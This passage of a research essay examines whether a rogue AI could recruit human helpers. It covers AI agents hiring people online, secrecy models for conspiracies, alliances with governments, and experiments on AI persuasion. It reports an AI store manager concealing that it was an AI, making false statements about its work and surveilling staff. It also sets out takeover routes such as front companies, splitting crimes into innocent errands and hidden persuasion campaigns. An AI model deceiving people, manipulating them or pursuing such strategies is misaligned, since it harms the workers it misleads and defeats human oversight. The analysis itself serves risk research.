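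It is hard to tell how many listings come from AI agents themselves. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. About a third had arrived through a software connection instead of the web page, often in bursts too fast to have been typed by hand. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 listings from 31 May, of which 676 carried the label "human" and 72 named an agent or bot. Neither figure shows how many employers were AIs. In February the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters human, including everyone who had used a software connection, and a person may be behind such a connection. For example, Mehta and Deshkumar describe an agent that ordered a delivery to a named person in Barcelona, apparently without human review. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes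 what seems to be the same advertisement, in which the agent requests a cold Pepsi for "my human David".

Few of these employers got much done. In February, workers had filled almost none of the places on offer, and 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no worker. By the end of May, posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, and two rival sites were nearly empty. A WIRED reporter who offered himself for hire earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

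Plenty of people were willing to work. In February the typical listing had 29 applicants, for a median payment of $25. Employers limited hiring by failing to choose anyone or never intending to pay. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters use listings to collect free work. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. A more competent and honest employer could have hired far more people from the same pool.

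An AI with a payment card and an account could also hire people through older platforms than RentAHuman, such as Fiverr or Upwork, where it would look like any other customer. Many people were taking doubtful work from strangers before any AI offered it. Earlier research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found that about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts.

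Money buys only limited help there, though. Slightly under half of the listings YeckehZaare examined required physical action. Liteplo says the jobs are basic because the site concentrates on tasks that anyone can do. An employer who cannot visit also has to check the work remotely, and 37% of the listings required a photograph and 31% some proof of identity. Listings labelled as an agent's or bot's were more likely than those labelled human to require physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). But the agent and bot listings came from only 20 account names, so the difference may not hold more generally.

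These checks help the AI trust its workers, but they also leave records that an investigator could use. Platforms can also screen listings for abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and tested them on the February data. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one wrongly. They worked because the abuse was crude, and a careful poster could word a request to avoid them.

### Working for an AI without knowing it

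Longer work requires an employer people find credible. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed them by telephone and decided whom to hire. It did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's own account. Luna mildly deceived these candidates about whom they would work for, and did so in the course of ordinary business, not as part of a plot.

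Luna has been a poor manager. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists Luna's false statements about what it had done in the shop, its surveillance of employees and its mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. In August 2026 Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then it had forgotten the policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey) reports that people at the company reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, and that such agents have trouble acting unless someone prompts them.

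An earlier test shows similar weaknesses. In 2025 the AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents work towards a shared goal, asked its agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. The agents recruited a host, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. The effort took 33 days, and AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records that the agents lost some of this time searching for venues and relying on a mailing list of 93 people that they had made up.

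Forgetfulness and fabrications like these would ruin a conspiracy that had to last for months. They are probably the strongest limit on AI employers today, but also one of the least likely to last. The agents in the park were mid-2025 systems, and every company that sells AI agents wants to fix the same faults for ordinary customers.

An AI's lack of legal standing may last longer. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's staff are formally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an AI agent has no legal identity, so a worker's contract must be with the developer, the account owner or the platform, though it is unclear which. Workers need a legal party they can sue if their wages stop.

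A rogue AI that wanted long-term staff would therefore need a person or company to act as its front. This is a real obstacle, but a small one if a single front can employ everyone else. The person who signs the papers might be an ally who knows the truth, like the owners on paper in Karnofsky's scenario, or another deceived employee, hired as a local manager by an owner they have never met.

### The innocent agent

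Criminal law gives people a reason to refuse to help a rogue AI, since anyone who knowingly takes part in a crime risks prison. But the law largely spares people who do not know they are taking part in one. An *innocent agent* is someone who is used by another person to commit a crime but is not guilty of it, usually because they do not know what they are doing. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, illustrates this with an old English case, *Saunders & Archer*. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child, but the wife was not convicted.

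Krook applies the rule to people hired by AI agents. If an AI divides a crime into errands that are each legal, the people who run the errands may all be innocent agents. They are protected only if they really don't know about the crime. A worker who suspects the truth and deliberately doesn't ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance. A worker who does know can't escape guilt on the grounds that the AI that gave the order cannot be prosecuted.

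The rule assigns the guilt to the person who planned the crime, but with a misaligned AI there may be no such person. The AI is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. If the user asked for something lawful and the developer did not foresee what happened, Krook finds that only the hired worker might be liable, and only if they knew. If the user cannot be traced, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find the worker responsible.

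Krook considers the liability of the user, the AI, its developer and the worker in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, one makes a party clearly liable, ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine leave the party not liable. This count overstates the gap in the law, because five of the nine are the AI itself, counted once in each scenario, and no one expected a court to punish it. The misaligned AI scenario is the more serious problem, because there the law may deter only workers who have found out enough to be liable.

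Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a court could convict them without proof of intent. Workers would then have a reason to ask questions before taking a job, but they would also need a way to get answers. On RentAHuman in February, they could not reliably tell whether an employer was human. Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to disclose this. Even so, strict liability would punish some people who had been deceived, and an AI that posed as a human customer on another platform would escape the disclosure rule.

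### How long a secret lasts

Timothy Lee's doubt about co-conspirators was that they would have to keep a secret for months or years. A simple model shows how quickly this becomes difficult. Suppose that each helper exposes the plan at a rate of $r$ per year, independently of the others. One helper then stays silent for $t$ years with probability $e^{-rt}$, and all $N$ helpers stay silent with probability

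$$P = e^{-rNt}.$$

If each helper has a 1% chance per year of giving away the secret, 100 helpers have a 37% chance of keeping it for one year, and 1,000 helpers have about a 0.005% chance. The result depends on the number of helper-years, $Nt$, so ten people for ten years are as risky as 100 people for one.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated how often people involved in a conspiracy expose it. He used three real conspiracies that came to light: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 4,000 per person per year, far below 1%.

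| Chance per year that one helper exposes the plan | Helper-years until exposure is as likely as not | 1,000 helpers silent for one year | 1,000 helpers silent for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.005% | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2,800 | 78% | 8% |
| 4 in a million | 170,000 | 99.6% | 96% |

Grimes's rates could be too high or too low for a rogue AI's helpers. He could not include secrets that never came out, which makes conspirators look more likely to talk than they are. But he also counted large workforces, many of whose members may have known little, which makes the people who did know look more discreet than they were. Most of those people had careers to protect and could tell themselves that their employer was legitimate. Someone who knew they were helping a machine seize power from humanity would have stronger reasons to talk, and governments would presumably reward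 them for it. For such helpers, a rate of 1% a year may even be too low, but nobody has measured it.

Even the lowest of these rates rules out a secret workforce of tens of millions, Cotra's guess at how many people it takes to sustain today's AI. If ten million people knew the plan, the model predicts about 40 leaks a year, with the first after about nine days on average. The need for secrecy limits a single attack much less than a slow build-up of power, because a small group can often stay silent for a short time. If each helper has a 1% chance of leaking per year, 100 helpers have a 96% chance of staying silent for two weeks.

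The larger weakness of the limit is that helpers can only leak what they know. Suppose $N_k$ people know the plan and $N_u$ do not, and that they expose it at the rates $r_k$ and $r_u$. The chance of silence is then

$$P = e^{-(r_k N_k + r_u N_u)t}.$$

As an illustration with invented rates, if ten allies who know the plan each have a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, and 10,000 errand-runners who don't know it each have a one-in-a-million chance, the secret has about a 90% chance of lasting the year. Nearly all of the risk comes from the ten allies. If all 10,010 people knew the plan and each had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of keeping it secret for the year would be effectively zero.

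An errand-runner exposes a plan only if they notice that something is wrong, tell someone, and are believed by a person who can connect the errand to the rest of the plan. The walker in Porto could have told the police only that a stranger had paid €9 for a video. A human gang leader needs lieutenants who understand much of the plan, because one person cannot direct thousands. An AI could use copies of itself instead, so that very few people know the plan.

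However, the formula leaves out a danger for the AI because it treats the helpers as independent. Errand-runners may share a platform, an employer's account and a source of money, so an investigator with the platform's records could find thousands of them at once, even if none of them had talked. When the helpers know nothing about the plan, watching payments and accounts is likely to achieve more than waiting for an informer.

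### Trading technology for territory

A government that sided with a rogue AI would not have to keep its support secret. North Korea's nuclear weapons programme is public knowledge, and it has continued anyway.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks Shulman, an AI risk researcher, how AIs could turn intelligence into physical power. Shulman begins with AIs that have secretly taken control of the servers they run on. They could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and use it to hire people, including criminals, under false pretences. He does not think this would be enough, because even tens of billions of stolen dollars would not pay for an army on the scale of a nation's.

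A government could give AIs help that they could not buy. Shulman expects that countries that have fallen behind in AI, or that the rest of the world has shut out, might give a great deal to catch up. He imagines AIs offering advanced technology to the leaders of North Korea, Russia or China in return for workers and infrastructure to build robots and data centres that the AIs would control. The two sides would have little reason to trust each other, so the AIs could start by handing over something whose value the government could verify immediately. They could also say that another country might accept if this one refused. Shulman would expect them to combine such offers with threats, and to use information stolen from the other side to help them negotiate better than any human politician.

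He also argues that AIs need fewer allies if they can arm the ones they have. He estimates that US forces destroyed about 100 times as much as they lost in the opening battles of the Iraq wars, largely because their weapons were more accurate. A single country with AI-designed weapons might quickly become too dangerous to attack, and could then build up its industry in safety.

Patel objects that no government would be stupid enough to help AIs build a robot army, though he can imagine an AI passing itself off as a human criminal group in need of servers. Shulman replies that the AIs could argue that they had never agreed to obey their makers, and that treating their partners well afterwards would require little of them. This might persuade some leaders, but even good arguments would not remove the risk to the AIs. At the start, the government has the land, the power supply and the guards,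 so it could take the first gifts and then switch the AIs off, or try to force them to work on its own terms. Knowing this, the AIs would want robots before they handed over their best technology, and the government would want the technology before it allowed the robots. The offer is also less attractive to a country that can build or steal an AI nearly as good.

A government might still go ahead because it misjudged its partner. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced shrewd southern segregationists that he was on their side. They promoted and funded him, and as president he did the opposite of what they had expected. Leaders who thought of the AI as a captured tool and the robots as their own would not think they were making a bargain with it.

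### Cortés and his allies

Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent, an analogy he credits to an OpenAI employee. The conquistadors could win local battles with their weapons, but they were too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone. Groups that resented Aztec rule joined them and made up the overwhelming majority of the force that overthrew the empire. Spain then gradually subjugated these allies too. Shulman thinks human factions, each trying to come out ahead, could similarly do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

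Hernán Cortés relied on local allies to defeat the Aztecs. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital the next year, he survived because the people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. About a thousand Spaniards took part in the siege that ended the war in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of local fighters.

But the Spaniards had advantages that a rogue AI would lack. They had bodies, so they could fight in the front line, hold an emperor hostage and punish an ally who changed sides. Until an AI has robots, it must rely on human allies to do these things, including using one group of allies to punish another. Cortés also received reinforcements, including most of the men whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. Spain went on sending settlers, soldiers and officials for generations, which turned a victory into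 lasting rule. A rogue AI would have to get this kind of support from the people it was trying to subdue. Smallpox also helped the Spaniards, independently of their weapons and diplomacy. It reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population during the war.

Some of the differences favour the AI. Cortés depended on an interpreter, the enslaved Nahua woman Malintzin, to negotiate, while an AI could speak to every faction at once, each in its own language. The AI's reinforcements would be copies of itself, which need computers but no ships. Destroying one copy would achieve little, whereas killing Cortés might have ended his expedition.

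The analogy is also based on a successful conquest and leaves out failed ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons, and four of them survived. A small, well-armed group of strangers does not reliably succeed, and its chances depend heavily on whether it finds a divided empire and neighbours eager to bring it down.

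The Tlaxcalans could not have foreseen what Spain would become, but Patel's second example, India, suggests that seeing the danger may not stop modern governments from making similar alliances. The British East India Company allied itself with one kingdom against another and slowly took over the subcontinent over about a century. The rulers who were still independent could see this happening, yet some of them kept making alliances with the Company because they feared their neighbours more. Needing human allies did not hold back the Company or Cortés for long, because each could usually find someone with a nearer enemy. A rogue AI would have the same opportunity wherever governments distrust one another more than they distrust it.

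## How much AI changes what people believe and do

Cortés and the East India Company found allies who already had a reason to fight. Where people have no such reason, a rogue AI would have to change what they believe or what they are willing to do. Timothy Lee doubts that it could. Researchers have since measured how much a conversation with an AI changes what people believe and do. They mostly report results in *percentage points* (pp), where one point is a difference of one step on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group.

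### The case that people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, thinks people are more stubborn than gullible. He argues this in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He starts from an evolutionary argument that he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication survives only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening did people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. Humans accept far more information from one another than other apes do, so Mercier infers that they must be good at checking it. He calls the checking mechanisms *open vigilance*. People can be open to what others tell them because they also check the message and its source.

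Mercier argues that conspiracy theories are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because many people who repeat them do not act as if they were true. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet out of fear, whereas someone who announces that the CIA organized the attacks of 11 September 2001 plainly does not expect the CIA to retaliate. A rogue AI needs people to do things, so it gains little from opinions that never lead to action.

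The record of political campaigns supports Mercier. His examples of failed mass persuasion range from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to *Not Born Yesterday*, the University of New England's summary of one of his talks. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 experiments with presidential campaign advertisements, which had small effects regardless of who sent the message or who saw it.

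The evolutionary argument is weaker than the campaign evidence. It shows that people benefit on average from listening to others, which can be true even if many lies succeed. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* raises a similar objection. It agrees that people are less gullible than they are reputed to be, but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful.

Mercier also makes an exception for conversation, which makes his view harder to apply to AI. He thinks people ignore mass persuasion partly because they cannot argue back. In everyday conversation, he says, they mostly change their minds when they should. In laboratory experiments, people readily give up a wrong answer to a logic puzzle once someone explains the right one. In field experiments, Broockman and Kalla found that canvassers who talked with people at length on the doorstep could shift their attitudes for months.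 A chatbot can hold long conversations with millions of people, while no campaign can afford to do so with every voter.

### From advertisements to conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI persuades people more through conversation than through a written message. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

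They also varied the AI itself, to see what made it more persuasive:

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its main training | 1.6 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 pp |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict what persuades (open models only) | 2.3 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
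| Information about the listener | 0.4 pp |

Using personal information made the least difference to how persuasive the AI was, although many people fear that AI will persuade by finding each person's weak spot. Techniques from psychology did not help much. When the AI copied the doorstep canvassers by drawing out people's own experiences and listening, it was less persuasive than when it simply tried to persuade. The second model raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, level with an older version of GPT-4o, so skill at persuasion does not depend on access to the most advanced systems.

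Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Almost 30% of its checkable claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all settings, apparently because an AI made to supply many facts runs short of true ones. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

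*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which Rand also worked on, reports four experiments about real votes: the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. After three to five rounds of chat, people who had favoured the other candidate moved towards the AI's candidate by about 4 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland. Researchers usually find smaller shifts from video advertisements. Rand told Scientific American that the findings challenge the common view that people hardly ever change their minds about politics. However, Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Few voters would agree to such a conversation, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

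### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this and gave the humans many advantages. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

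| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
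| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 hours with a coaching tool, and more research | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasion was too small to tell apart from chance. The last row compares the debaters with AI only in the round after the coaching. Measured in the same way, AI's lead before the coaching was 6.0 pp. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual people was above the AI average. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

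Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its persuasive lead over coached debaters when it had to match the debaters' average message length and writing speed. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With both restrictions in place, its lead fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, with a margin of error of under 2 points either way. The researchers imposed the restrictions together, so the result does not separate the effect of length from that of speed.

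The most likely explanation is the amount of information the AI provided. The restrictions cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining advantage for AI. A correlation across 13 groups is weak evidence by itself, but the 2025 experiments, which randomly assigned the instruction to use facts, support the same explanation.

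This is a small problem for an AI that tries to pass as a person, as it would with most of the deceived helpers in Karnofsky's scenario. Participants rated the slowed AI as more human, so to keep up the disguise in a text conversation, an AI would have to give up its advantage and argue only as well as a coached debating champion. But few such champions are available for hire, and an AI could argue with thousands of people at once.

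The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Mercier expects professed beliefs not to lead to action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extends to behaviour, at least when the behaviour is legal, kind and costs no more than £1.

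### False claims and manipulation

Participants were bad at noticing when the AI's facts were wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims correlated with persuasion, and with a feeling of having learned a lot, about as strongly as true ones did. This result is the hardest to reconcile with open vigilance.

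Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, offers a hypothesis that could explain this. He suggests that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past people's usual checks, even if nobody intends to deceive. Fluency is a plausible example. A person who produces 37 relevant facts in a quarter of an hour has usually studied the subject, so listeners have reason to be impressed. But an AI can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theories as effectively as it lowered it.

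People are harder to mislead when they have something to check a claim against. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-question quiz in which participants earned money for correct answers. On each question, a human or AI partner tried to talk them into either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders, who also earned money for success. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70% right, while those Claude was misleading got 55%.

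But Claude's advantage over the human persuaders, about 13 points at first, shrank by roughly a point with every question. When participants stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later compliance with Claude fell from 73% to 61%. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall in this way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over humans, and its influence also declined.

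This is roughly the vigilance Mercier describes, among people who knew some of the answers and could notice when their partner was wrong. Someone hearing unfamiliar statistics about housing policy can't check them that way. Compliance also did not fall significantly on questions where the AI argued for the truth, so an AI that was honest for months and then lied once, about something its listener could not check, might keep its influence until it was too late. Liu and colleagues did not test that pattern.

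Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants had to form a view on a public policy, divide money between a safe and a risky investment fund, or choose between two food supplements. One group read information cards that favoured one side. A second group chatted with an AI told to promote that side without deceiving anyone. A third group chatted with an AI told to promote it and to manipulate them, for instance by appealing to fear or guilt or by inventing urgency. Everyone then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to give up some of their pay.

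Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If a share $p_1$ of the AI group does something and a share $p_0$ of the card group does it, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)},$$

so 1 means no difference. The percentages below come from their raw counts. The rows about switching sides include only people whose first view was opposed to the side that the cards or the AI promoted.

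| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio, manipulative AI against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Finance: invested some of their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.5 |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.1 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.3 (could be chance) |
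| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.2 (could be chance) |

The AI changed minds more than it changed behaviour, and it did best in finance and worst in health. The differences between topics partly reflect how persuasive the cards were. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, changed more minds than the finance cards did. Participants also found the AI repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The odds ratios measure what conversation adds beyond the cards, which were also one-sided, so they can't be compared directly with Hackenburg's percentage points.

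Telling the AI to manipulate people changed what it wrote much more than what they did. In the policy conversations, 30% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had those instructions, compared with 9% when it had only a goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. The manipulative version did change more beliefs about health and strengthen more existing views about finance. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while casting doubt on other sources of information and blaming outsiders were correlated with more. The AI may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, so the correlation does not show that guilt backfires. But the results do suggest that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to judge how dangerous an AI's influence is, because an AI that argues politely from selected facts may influence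 people just as much.

### Size and decay

An AI's persuasion might have limited effect if each conversation changes people only slightly, the change fades, the AI reaches few people, or others argue against it.

The size of the effect is the weakest of these protections. An average shift of 13 percentage points from 15 minutes of text is far more than campaigns achieve. Most people who opposed a proposal were still not persuaded, so an AI could not count on persuading any particular person, but it may not need to. If one person in a hundred would agree to some request, an AI that asks a hundred people has a 63% chance of at least one yes. About 99 people would also refuse, and any of them could report it. For an AI that has to stay hidden, the risk of being reported is probably a tighter limit than its skill at arguing.

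Future systems may persuade better, though bigger models alone would not change much. If the trend in the 2025 experiments holds, a hundred times as much computing power would add about 3 percentage points to their persuasive effect. Better training produced larger gains, and nobody knows how large those gains could become.

The best-supported limit on AI persuasion is that its effects fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments returned, 5 to 10 months after taking part. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. Effects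 also faded in shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 policy experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained among voters after more than a month.

An AI that wants lasting supporters therefore has to keep persuading them, so decay is a serious obstacle to ruling by consent. Decay does much less to prevent a single act. The people who gave money to Save the Children had already given it, even if they thought differently of the charity by the autumn. A technician who is persuaded to let an AI onto a network may regret it within a week, but by then the AI has already used the access.

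Repeated contact could also cancel out the decay. Suppose a first conversation moves someone by $E$ and the furthest they could ever move is $M$. Each later conversation closes the same fraction of whatever distance remains, and a share $d$ of the shift survives from one conversation to the next. After many conversations, the shift settles at

$$S = \frac{E}{1 - d\,(1 - E/M)}.$$

If $E$ is 12.9 pp, $M$ is 50 pp and 40% of the shift survives a month, one conversation a month holds the person at a shift of about 18 pp. If the fading is spread evenly over the month, about 97% of the shift survives each day, and daily conversations would hold the person at about 46 pp, close to the maximum. Even if each daily conversation had only a tenth of the measured strength, the shift would be about 23 pp.

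These figures illustrate how much frequency could matter and are not forecasts. The real value of $E$ might fall quickly, because an AI can run out of new arguments and people get bored. In Liu's quiz, the AI's influence shrank over just ten questions. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up measured the effect that remained after one encounter with an AI, so it is only weak evidence about an AI that people talk to every day. They say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

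### Reach and competition

An AI can persuade only the people who pay attention to it. If 5% of a population had a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion would move by about 0.6 percentage points, and only about 0.1 points would remain by the follow-up. Ordinary persuasion has the same limit. Mercier told Freethink, in *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, that committed supporters of one side, who have already made up their minds, consume 80–90% of online misinformation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI without being paid.

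How much this limits a rogue AI depends on where it is running. A copy that has escaped to stolen servers starts with no audience. It has to get past identity checks and spam filters and then persuade strangers to reply. But a misaligned model inside a general-purpose chatbot would have an audience from the start, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots every week and ask them for advice unprompted. The company that runs it, though, can read the conversations and replace the model. So the evidence on reach is reassuring about an escaped AI, but very little of that reassurance extends to one that its makers still trust.

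Indirect evidence suggests that competing messages weaken persuasion. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero comes from general elections, when voters constantly hear from both sides. The AI in Lin's study moved people less in the US presidential race than in Canada or Poland, perhaps because Americans had already heard so much about the candidates, though the countries also differ in other ways. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 percentage points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Costello and colleagues also found that a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the first, could undo new conspiracy beliefs.

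That last result is encouraging, but it depended on someone knowing that the first conversation had taken place. Opponents can reply to a public election advertisement but not to a private chat they don't know about, so the better an AI hides its campaign, the less competition it faces. Other AI systems could offer opposing arguments if people consulted several of them and the systems did not share the same aims. In the main experiments on persuasion, each participant heard from one persuader at a time, which is when competition protects people least.

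### What paid chats cannot show

The researchers paid their participants, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would be in everyday life. Someone who earns about £12 an hour to discuss housing policy will read 294-word replies that they would otherwise skip. People who join survey panels also differ from those who don't. British results may not apply in other countries either. In DeepMind's study, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States showed a significant difference.

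Other features of the experiments may make the effects look too small. The AI had one short text conversation with a stranger, on a subject it did not choose, and had nothing to offer but arguments. A rogue AI could pay people, do favours for them, choose when to approach them and invent other people who agree with it. Researchers could not ethically let an AI try all of that on unsuspecting volunteers.

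The largest gap between these experiments and an AI takeover is in the stakes. No participant had to break a law, betray an employer or keep a secret from their family, which are the things Lee thinks an AI could not get people to do. Participants gave up a few pounds at most, and the effects on such sacrifices were often smaller than those on opinion. A donation of 21 pence doesn't show whether people would help an AI seize power. The average effect on paid strangers is also a poor guide to how much an AI could influence someone who has confided in it every evening for a year.

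## Followers, attached users and trusting decision-makers

The persuasion experiments measured average effects, which can be very small even when a few people change completely. An AI would have to move the average voter to win an election, but it could get through a locked door by persuading one person with a key.

More than a billion people now use AI. If one user in 100,000 became devoted enough to a system to do whatever it asked, it would have 10,000 followers. An experiment would probably miss them. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study had 6,923 participants, and at that rate it would have a 93% chance of including no followers.

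### From 10,000 followers to a useful one

Most of the 10,000 would be no use to an AI that wanted power, because it needs people who stay reliable for months, have a relevant skill and can reach something that matters. If a half, a fifth and a twentieth of them meet those three conditions, 50 people remain. If the shares are a tenth, a tenth and a thousandth, the expected number is 0.1, and the AI probably has nobody. These shares are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three traits are unrelated. People whose devotion wrecks their lives may also lose the jobs that gave them access, which would make the useful group smaller. But engineers at AI companies spend more time with these systems than almost anyone else, which might make the group larger.

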